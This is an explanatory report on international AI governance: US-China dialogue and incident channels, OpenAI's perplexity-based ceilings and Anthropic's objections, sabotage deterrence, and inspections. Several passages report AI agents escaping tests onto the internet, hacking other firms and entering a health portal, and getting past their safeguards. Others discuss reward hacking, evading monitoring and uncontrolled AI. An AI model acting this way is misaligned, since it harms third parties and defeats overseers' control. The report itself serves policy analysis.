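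OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down separately. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, as in a coordination game.

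On November 30, Dario Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents his proposals as a minimum. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing toward superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

China's government has rejected calls to slow AI development. It sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Amodei made that view easy to believe by writing that the United States and its partners should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down.

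Arithmetic supports the Chinese objection. If the United States is three months ahead and both countries halve their pace, the lead grows to six months because China takes twice as long to cover the same ground. A fixed ceiling would instead eliminate the lead, since the United States would stop when it reached the ceiling and China, at its present pace, would catch up three months later. The country with more chips could still run more copies of its models, but its models would no longer be better. Beijing should therefore prefer a ceiling, while a government that wants to preserve America's lead should prefer an equal slowdown.

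### Could the threat of trade restrictions bring China into a deal?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib accept that China won't sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States must be ready to sharply restrict trade, and use that threat to encourage a mutual deal. If China could no longer buy the chips it needs, refusing a deal might leave it even further behind than accepting one.

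In the model by Abraham and colleagues, it matters that the deal is mutual because a country needs less pressure to hold back when its rival is also holding back. In the example where the shared danger is counted as a loss of 10, a country gains 24 by racing if its rival is also racing, but only 14 if its rival is holding back. Trade restrictions would therefore have to impose a loss of more than 24 on China to make it slow down alone, but anything above 14 would keep it in a deal that the United States was also keeping.

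The threat is therefore much weaker if the United States won't slow down too. President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" in September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Chinese negotiators who took these statements seriously would expect to get nothing in return for concessions.

China must also believe that signing would spare it the restrictions. The United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, and China regards many of these controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. If China expects the controls to continue even if it signs, the threat of restrictions gives it no reason to sign. The United States would have to promise to relax the controls and risk losing some of the lead that they protect.

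How well the threat of a chip cutoff works also depends on timing. A cutoff stops new chips from reaching China but leaves it with those it has, which its researchers can use more efficiently each year. It would have little effect within a few months, and over many years it would encourage China to build more of its own chip factories. The threat should work best if superintelligence is several years away, and worst if automated research is about to begin.

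Trade restrictions have advantages over sabotage. A government can introduce them gradually, everyone knows who imposed them, and it can lift them if the other side agrees to terms. They could strengthen an offer that gives China something it wants, such as a ceiling at which it can catch up, but they probably couldn't replace such an offer.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's objections

Altman and Brockman propose a series of ceilings that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The ceilings could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argue that humans might be unable to control a superintelligence vastly beyond their understanding, even if it shared their aims. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*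 (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the ceilings and what governments would do.

The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text in small pieces and gives a probability for each piece that might come next. If the *N* pieces that actually came next had the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ... *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

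(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-eight chance would score 8, and one that gave it a one-in-four chance would score 4, so a lower score is better. Developers usually report the logarithm of this score, called the loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures as a first step toward a shared measure of intelligence. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. According to Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a compute limit at that level would not have covered them.

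But perplexity also misses capabilities gained after pretraining. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of the company's own models and explained why loss makes a poor speed limit. Developers measure it after pretraining and can then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable without changing that figure.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives Kaplan's numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has a loss of 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

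Kaplan adds that companies could manipulate the measure once it became a target. They might also use reinforcement learning to get around the limit, and flawed rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. InfoCom reports that Pachocki accepts some of the criticism, including that labs' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they depend on the company's internal code.

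These objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, but Altman and Brockman want to combine it with other evaluations. Kaplan's list includes tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors stationed inside the companies. He would also make a company wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. That rule would slow automated research directly and cover the unreleased models that disclosure laws mostly miss.

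The two companies are closer on what a developer should have to prove. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Kaplan agrees that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but thinks better models used as monitors could still catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment.

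### The case against binding limits

A binding limit on advanced AI would restrain only the countries that obey it. Cheating is a serious worry because nobody has yet shown that inspectors could detect a determined violator. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that rushing AI rules into law would make the United States "lose the race to China."

Countries outside the agreement are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up with them, probably within a couple of years. Many governments and companies could afford the chips needed for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which number about 290. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after four years it would take only four chips to train an equally capable model.

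The treaty is meant to remove the need for sabotage, but it could end up depending on it, because its last resort is to disrupt the offender's project. Doing so would risk war with a nuclear power, and might drive a weaker country's project underground, as happened in Iraq after the raid on Osirak.

The halt could mean giving up enormous benefits. AI already helps researchers look for new treatments, and over several decades many people might die of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure. Nobody knows the size of the danger that the halt is meant to reduce. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, but in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome that high. The halt might also fail if a secret project continued, and the world would then lose the benefits of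 AI while still facing the danger.

These arguments are strong against a decades-long halt but weaker against an off switch, which gives up few benefits until somebody uses it. Bessent's claim that China won't pause is also less certain than it sounds. Beijing says it objects to a slowdown that preserves American dominance, and it might respond differently to a ceiling that let it catch up.

Some specialists propose alternatives to a grand agreement. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that the United States and China could begin by sharing good cybersecurity practices and keeping AI away from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. This requires no inspectors and very little trust. But each country would also keep advancing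 its AI and would be tempted to drop any precaution that slowed it down.

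## What have governments agreed so far?

By December 5, 2026, no government had accepted an international limit on how capable its AI may become. The United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in military decisions. Other governments had signed or proposed broader declarations, none of them legally binding.

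### The American and Chinese record

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced very little consensus and no agreement, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Neither government had to give up much, since neither had said it wanted AI to make that decision. This promise is still the most specific rule on AI that both governments have published.

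In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in The Standard. It began in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session as part of their regular trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of the visit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. Accounts of the two leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, differ more.

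| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," to meet again by November | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," to meet again in November |
| Incidents (September) | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | People must always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | The two countries should make sure AI stays under human control |

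The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text still says AI. The choice of word hardly matters, but the mismatch shows that one government may announce an agreement that the other's text doesn't reflect.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that possible topics he had mentioned earlier included uncontrolled AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

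It is unclear whether the November session took place. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for November 27. By December 5, there was no public report that it had happened or produced anything. The two sides may have held it quietly or postponed it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.

### What did the two presidents agree in Shenzhen?

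The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions." No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems.

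Bessent's first sentence sets a rule for every military decision, while the second sets one only for major actions. Many warships have guns that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person, because a person would be too slow. Using AI to control such a gun would seem to break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

Neither government has explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation and leave the individual strikes to AI, or would have to confirm each strike. Even an officer who confirms each strike would have little control over the decision if they approved a hundred targets in a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

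Neither the United States nor China has said how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a written rule would be hard to verify, since outsiders can rarely tell from a strike whether a person or a program chose the target. The Trump-Xi understanding covers far more than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but that promise is in writing and both sides describe it in the same words.

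### What the incident channel lacks

In June an agent from the US company OpenAI got into an Australian government health portal without permission. If something similar happened between the United States and China, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

VOA asked several specialists what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other to incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. As of November 17, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds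 Remain Unclear* (2026).

If an American developer's agents escaped from a test and disabled a hospital in Chengdu, the developer might not realize it for days or weeks, as in the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even then, neither California's law nor any federal AI law would require the developer to tell Washington. The Chinese government would probably hear about the attack from the hospital long before the American government had anything to report through the channel.

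The channel might therefore be most useful for asking questions. Chinese officials could ask whether an American model had escaped before concluding that the American government had attacked them. But American officials would need the authority to get a fast answer from the developers, which is another reason the domestic rules matter. China's rules leave a similar gap for unreleased models.

The specialists also suggest different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The first threshold could produce many alerts if testing incidents stay as common as they were in 2026. The second would leave out near misses that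 could give both countries time to prepare.

A sensible compromise would be for technical staff to exchange minor cases in batches, with urgent alerts reserved for serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, proposes quickly informing the two leaders of the most dangerous incidents, such as those affecting nuclear command systems.

Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The other government would want logs or other evidence, but these might reveal how the developer's systems work or how its agents got past their safeguards. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

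### Is it worth having anyway?

Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks (2026) that the dialogue and the channel are best judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. They could make an accidental conflict less likely, but they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they include no verification or penalties.

Lonergan gives reasons to worry about an incident involving AI. Armed forces are beginning to use AI to analyze intelligence and suggest courses of action, and some language models have readily recommended using nuclear weapons in simulated crises. In spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI reportedly came close to causing a war between the United States and China. A channel for discussing incidents would help with such an error only if the officials who received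 the report doubted it enough to ask the other government about it.

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which the two governments set up as a teleprinter link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the ship were going to help it. An incident channel is meant for almost exactly this kind of message, in which one side explains something the other can see but might misread.

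The hotline's later record is less impressive. A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but it does little to stop a government from acting deliberately. The superpowers used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but the United States still raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. On October 31, 2016, President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, but the emails that Russian hackers had stolen were already public.

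In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their warships and aircraft had been shadowing and harassing one another, sometimes causing collisions. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Naval officers from both sides met regularly to go over complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to sail there.

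Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, the agreement described specific behavior that a captain could see from the bridge, so both navies knew when someone had broken it. A comparable AI agreement might forbid testing hacking agents with access to the open internet, or require developers to label their agents' traffic so that a victim could identify it. Complying with either rule would reveal little about a model's capabilities, but the victim would still have to detect the intrusion.

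A military hotline may go unused when it could be most useful, because one government can withhold communication as a form of protest, as China has done with the United States. The two countries' defense ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China canceled several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea. Six months later, Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States. High-level military contact resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

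In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese announcement gave few details. Regular exchanges on AI between technical staff may hold up better than an emergency line, because people who already talk every month have less reason to treat a call as a political gesture. But the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. A new trade war could therefore end the AI talks too.

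Lonergan warns that governments can easily abandon confidence-building measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing the military information that a European agreement called for. Negotiating them can also become an end in itself. Still, Lonergan thinks that well-defined efforts to help rivals communicate are usually better than nothing. That seems right for the incident channel, provided that somebody decides what it is for. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

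### What do Washington and Beijing say about limits?

Trump has spoken both for and against limits on AI. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterward he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, far more than the public models suggest. At the summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation." He later told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

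These positions are compatible if the regulations are light and each country writes its own. They are hard to reconcile with a shared limit on capability, because that would erase the lead Trump wants to keep.

In his CNBC interview, Bessent said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defense is for American labs to stay at the frontier. His claim about Chinese models does not account for the attack on Hugging Face. The administration has continued trying to keep American labs ahead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it introduced new rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

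China's government asks for human control of AI and a larger role for the United Nations. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and describes talks with Washington as a useful addition. When a journalist asked on November 16 about a reported AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, the ministry said nobody should divide the field along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the business outlet Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). China has also been building its own group through AI partnerships with 28 countries, announced in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

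Human control would still permit a superintelligence that obeyed its operators, which is the outcome each country has most reason to fear from the other. In a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests a more practical subject for the next round of talks: what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could start by comparing testing practices, as Bessent proposed, which would not require them to agree on who should lead.

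### The Paris Call, the United Nations and Britain

Other governments have been more willing to sign declarations on AI safety, but none of the recent initiatives requires a country to limit its AI.

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate," which each can interpret for itself. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could still matter, because two of the developers whose agents caused that summer's incidents have signed.

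The United States, Britain, the European Union and seven other members launched an international network of national testing institutes in November 2024 to develop shared methods for testing advanced models. China was not among them. The network can help its members agree on how to interpret test results, which would be necessary for any future limit based on capabilities. It has no power to make developers submit models or act on the results.

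Britain wants a further-reaching agreement when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office, announced that he plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact could reach the United States and China, which the Paris Call did not, because both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

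UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most ambitious request on November 23, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This fits Beijing's stated preference for the UN and conflicts with Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation." Guterres cannot require any state to join. The Security Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States and China can each veto them.

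## Do the three strategies support or undermine one another?

A global framework of the kind Guterres wants would need a way to deal with states that broke it, and the most forceful tool anyone has proposed is sabotage. MAIM's supporters think the threat of sabotage would make rivals more willing to accept inspections and limits. The threat could also lead rivals to hide their projects and distrust each other's offers.

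### What inspectors learn, attackers can use

A government that threatens sabotage has to know what its rival is building. Inspections would help, but inspectors would also learn how well a data center is defended and what it depends on. Under MAIM this exposure is partly intentional, since projects have to stay vulnerable to sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like.

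A country that shares information about its AI facilities cannot ensure that a rival uses it only to deter a race. Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that in a war over Taiwan, either superpower might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. Information that a country shared to keep the peace would then help its enemy choose targets. Sharing the locations of large sites adds little danger because satellites can already see them, but sharing security arrangements adds more.

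In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose limiting what inspectors see through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would make military AI recognizable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks, so inspectors could leave most civilian AI alone. Companies would have reason to join because governments might pay more for compliant systems and exclude other suppliers. The cartel might work for weapons, but it would do little about fully automated AI research, which a company can carry out on ordinary commercial chips.

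Deterrence also gives developers a reason to stay silent. Suppose an American company truthfully reports that AI now runs its research without people. Under MAIM, China could treat that report as grounds for sabotage, so the company might hide its progress even if American law punishes lying. The two governments could weaken this incentive by promising that any project that lets inspectors in will get time to stop before anyone attacks it.

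### Does a threat make agreement easier?

In Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, which closely resembles MAIM, rivals must be able to detect and stop a secret project within its "breakout time," the time it needs to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. If the breakout time is six months, and rivals need four months to detect the project and three more to decide on a response and carry it out, they will be a month too late. Better monitoring could shorten the time rivals need to detect the project, and dismantling data centers or chip factories could lengthen the breakout time.

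Most of those improvements require an agreement, so a stable threat may depend on cooperation from the start. Barnett and Scher suggest early agreements to track chips and to prohibit data centers in bunkers or on submarines. With enough such measures, the scenario would resemble their preferred Off Switch. They warn that AI systems able to automate research could make breakout times very short even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete those systems, and verifying this would be hard.

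An agreement may also need a threat behind it. In the example based on the model by Abraham and colleagues, with *c* at 40, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will. If a country that races expects to lose 8 to sabotage, its gain from racing falls from 24 to 16, and the confidence it needs to hold back falls to 16/40, or 40 percent. But threats may also reduce each country's confidence that the other will hold back. If that confidence drops from 65 to 35 percent, below the 40 percent needed, two countries that would have cooperated without the threats will race.

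Nobody has measured how much trust such threats would destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each could annihilate the other, so threats don't rule out agreements. But Iran kept inspectors out of its damaged nuclear sites after the 2025 attacks. These few cases suggest that a threat leaves more room for agreement if nobody has to carry it out.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, recommends cooperation and is undecided about deterrence. The paper starts from the usual argument for racing and revises the payoffs to each country in three steps:

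| | Both hold back | A country races alone | Both race | A country holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual argument for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size. In the third row, a country still can't do worse by racing than by holding back, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy by that point. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. A country has a positive reason to hold back only in the last row, which assumes that cooperation brings large benefits. The argument is therefore a good case that both countries would gain from a reliable agreement, but it doesn't settle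 whether they can get one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want verification and enforcement to make an agreement reliable, though they find few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons for doubting that deterrence lowers the overall risk. It would be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without huge data centers. Like other critics, they note that it works only if leaders on both sides already fear AI development beyond the redline. Deterrence might also encourage governments to train AI systems to outmaneuver a hostile power, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power themselves. But an AI race could lead to nuclear war too, and they can't say whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous.

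They do see how deterrence and cooperation could work together. Deterrence could provide more time to find safeguards, and cooperation could improve the chance of finding them each year. Suppose that chance is 10 percent without cooperation and 20 percent with it. Over two years, cooperation raises the chance of success from 19 to 36 percent. If deterrence stretches the two years to six, the chance is 47 percent without cooperation and 74 percent with it. But if the threats cause so much hostility that the yearly chance falls to 5 percent, the chance over six years is only 26 percent, lower than the 36 percent from two years of cooperation.

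Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic. In their judgment, the Threat of Sabotage carries a high risk of war, compared with a low risk under a halt, and a medium risk of losing control of AI. One of their reasons is that even if the United States and China gave up trying to dominate each other, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic gain.

The claim that deterrence leads to cooperation is most convincing when the threat enforces a rule that both sides have accepted. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, reserves disruption for a state that has defied inspections and sanctions. A government acting on inspectors' findings would be less likely to hit a harmless project than one acting on its spies' guesses.

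### From a company's report to a foreign government

The US-China incident channel can carry only what the two governments know. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped onto the internet and hacked other companies. Mandatory federal reports could give the US government this kind of information to share.

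Such reports could also leak secrets to a rival. A foreign government needs to know which systems the agents are attacking and how to block the agents, but not how the developer trained them. American officials could send an urgent warning before negotiating over the technical details.

The Institute for Progress wants the FBI, NSA and CIA to help AI companies track and mislead foreign industrial spies. This could protect valuable research, but it would undermine MAIM, which depends on Chinese spies having an accurate picture of American projects. If China discovered the deception, it might also trust official US warnings less.

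Even accurate information is of limited use if nobody can act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's abilities stay within the range the developer can manage. Tests can show that the next model will fall outside that range, but this helps little if competition prevents the developer from stopping. An agreement that lets every developer stop at the same point would make those tests, and the laws requiring companies to disclose them, much more valuable.

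### Making it survivable to lose the race

Two proposals from RAND researchers would make a rival's success less frightening rather than try to prevent it. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy would replace an all-out attempt to be first.

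A related plan, which Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium," would replace MAIM's threat with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, protect its society against attacks and accidents. It would still threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked it.

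In the model by Abraham and colleagues, resilience raises *B*, the value of coming second. If *B* rises from 20 to 50, the gain from racing falls from 24 to 15 and, with *c* at 40, a country needs to be only 38 percent confident that its rival will hold back. This is slightly better than what the threat of sabotage achieved in the earlier example, and it doesn't require threatening an AI project.

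Resilience has drawbacks too, however. Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a country must pay for most defenses in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Some attacks are so cheap that a poor chance of success won't discourage attackers. Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make inspections harder and which a believer in MAIM could see as preparation for a bid for dominance. Duplicate data centers at declared locations would cause less suspicion.

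The larger weakness is that neither plan stops a reckless developer. If one AI project improved much faster than Mazarr expects and its operators lost control, better-protected hospitals and power grids might not be enough.

Still, many of these defenses would be useful under any strategy. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats them as a way to compete in a world of recurring AI accidents. Suppose AI adds 5 percent a year to the leader's output but accidents cost it 3 percent, while a more careful follower gains 4 percent and loses 1. If their economies start at the same size, the follower's will be about 10 percent larger after ten years. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also prioritized stronger infrastructure, faster analysis of cyberattacks and a response plan prepared in advance. All three would help whether the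 attacker was a government, a criminal or an AI system.

### Why terrorists and uncontrolled AI need a different answer

MAIM threatens projects that are too large to hide, but a terrorist who downloads a model may need only a few computers and, as Barnett and Scher point out, may plan to die in the attack. Incident reporting and treaties don't restrain terrorists either, since they take part in neither. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using biological weapons than about states, because states can deter one another and have to protect their own people. Fearon thinks it obvious that some people would try to create a deadly, highly infectious pathogen if AI let anyone do so.

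The three strategies may keep people from building a dangerous AI, or warn others about it, but once the AI is acting against its operators, somebody still has to find it and shut it down.

Nonproliferation fills part of this gap. Chip controls make it harder to train or run powerful models, and security makes it harder to steal their weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three. The Institute for Progress wants guidelines for reaching level four or five. Level five should withstand the most determined hackers working for a major state, but reaching it would conflict with MAIM's need for projects that superpowers can still sabotage. A highly secure data center could also make it harder for a model to escape during tests. RAND estimates that a small demonstration facility would cost $37 million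 to $50 million and a larger one $277 million to $345 million.

Protecting the weights of the best models keeps their abilities from terrorists only until another developer publishes a comparable model. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese and open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier, and it expected Chinese organizations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year. In October Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, and Raschka's estimate for early December was about three months. The methods differ, so these figures don't prove that the gap shrank by five months, but they suggest that secrecy alone keeps such abilities from terrorists for months rather than years.

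A few months can be enough to fix software. The Institute for Progress says that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. At that rate, defenders' tools are about three times as capable as attackers' with an eight-month lead, but only one and a half times as capable with a three-month lead. Biological defenses take longer, because governments have to stockpile respirators and build factories for vaccines and medicines.

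Stronger controls could extend the delay. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could increase this to more than a hundred times. That would add several months to the American lead. Preventing Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American models might add another seven months, according to a US industry estimate. In October, the institute said Washington could double the current lead by the end of 2027 with powers it already has.

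But the institute also estimates that training may become at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a project that needs a hundred thousand chips today would need a thousand in two years, so controls only give defenders time. Controls also can't stop a developer that already has a powerful model from publishing it. To keep such a model from terrorists, the United States would need China's cooperation on open-weight models and would also have to restrain American developers from publishing theirs.

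### Two packages compared

Under the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations, the government would first prepare by learning more about automated AI research, improving its ability to test models and developing ways to verify agreements. If this research later crossed a danger threshold, companies would shift people and chips toward safety work, defenses or useful products. Meanwhile, the United States would extend its lead and discuss risk guidelines and verification with China.

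Another proposal relies on deterrence by a coalition of states. Countries such as France and Britain could form the coalition without waiting for the superpowers, announce which AI projects they would not tolerate and press other countries to join. The eventual goal is an international organization that runs most frontier computing in a few secure facilities. Both the organization and its individual members could stop dangerous work there, partly to keep the organization from becoming too powerful.

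| | Institute for Progress | Coalition of states |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | Collect information, test verification tools and strengthen defenses | Form a coalition and announce what its members will not tolerate |
| Later steps | Redirect automated research if it becomes too dangerous | Move most frontier computing into shared facilities |
| Source of pressure | A larger American lead and control over chips | Loss of access to computing, shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, intervention by one state |
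| Main cost | Public spending, and friction with China over export controls | Countries give up exclusive control of their most valuable AI facilities |

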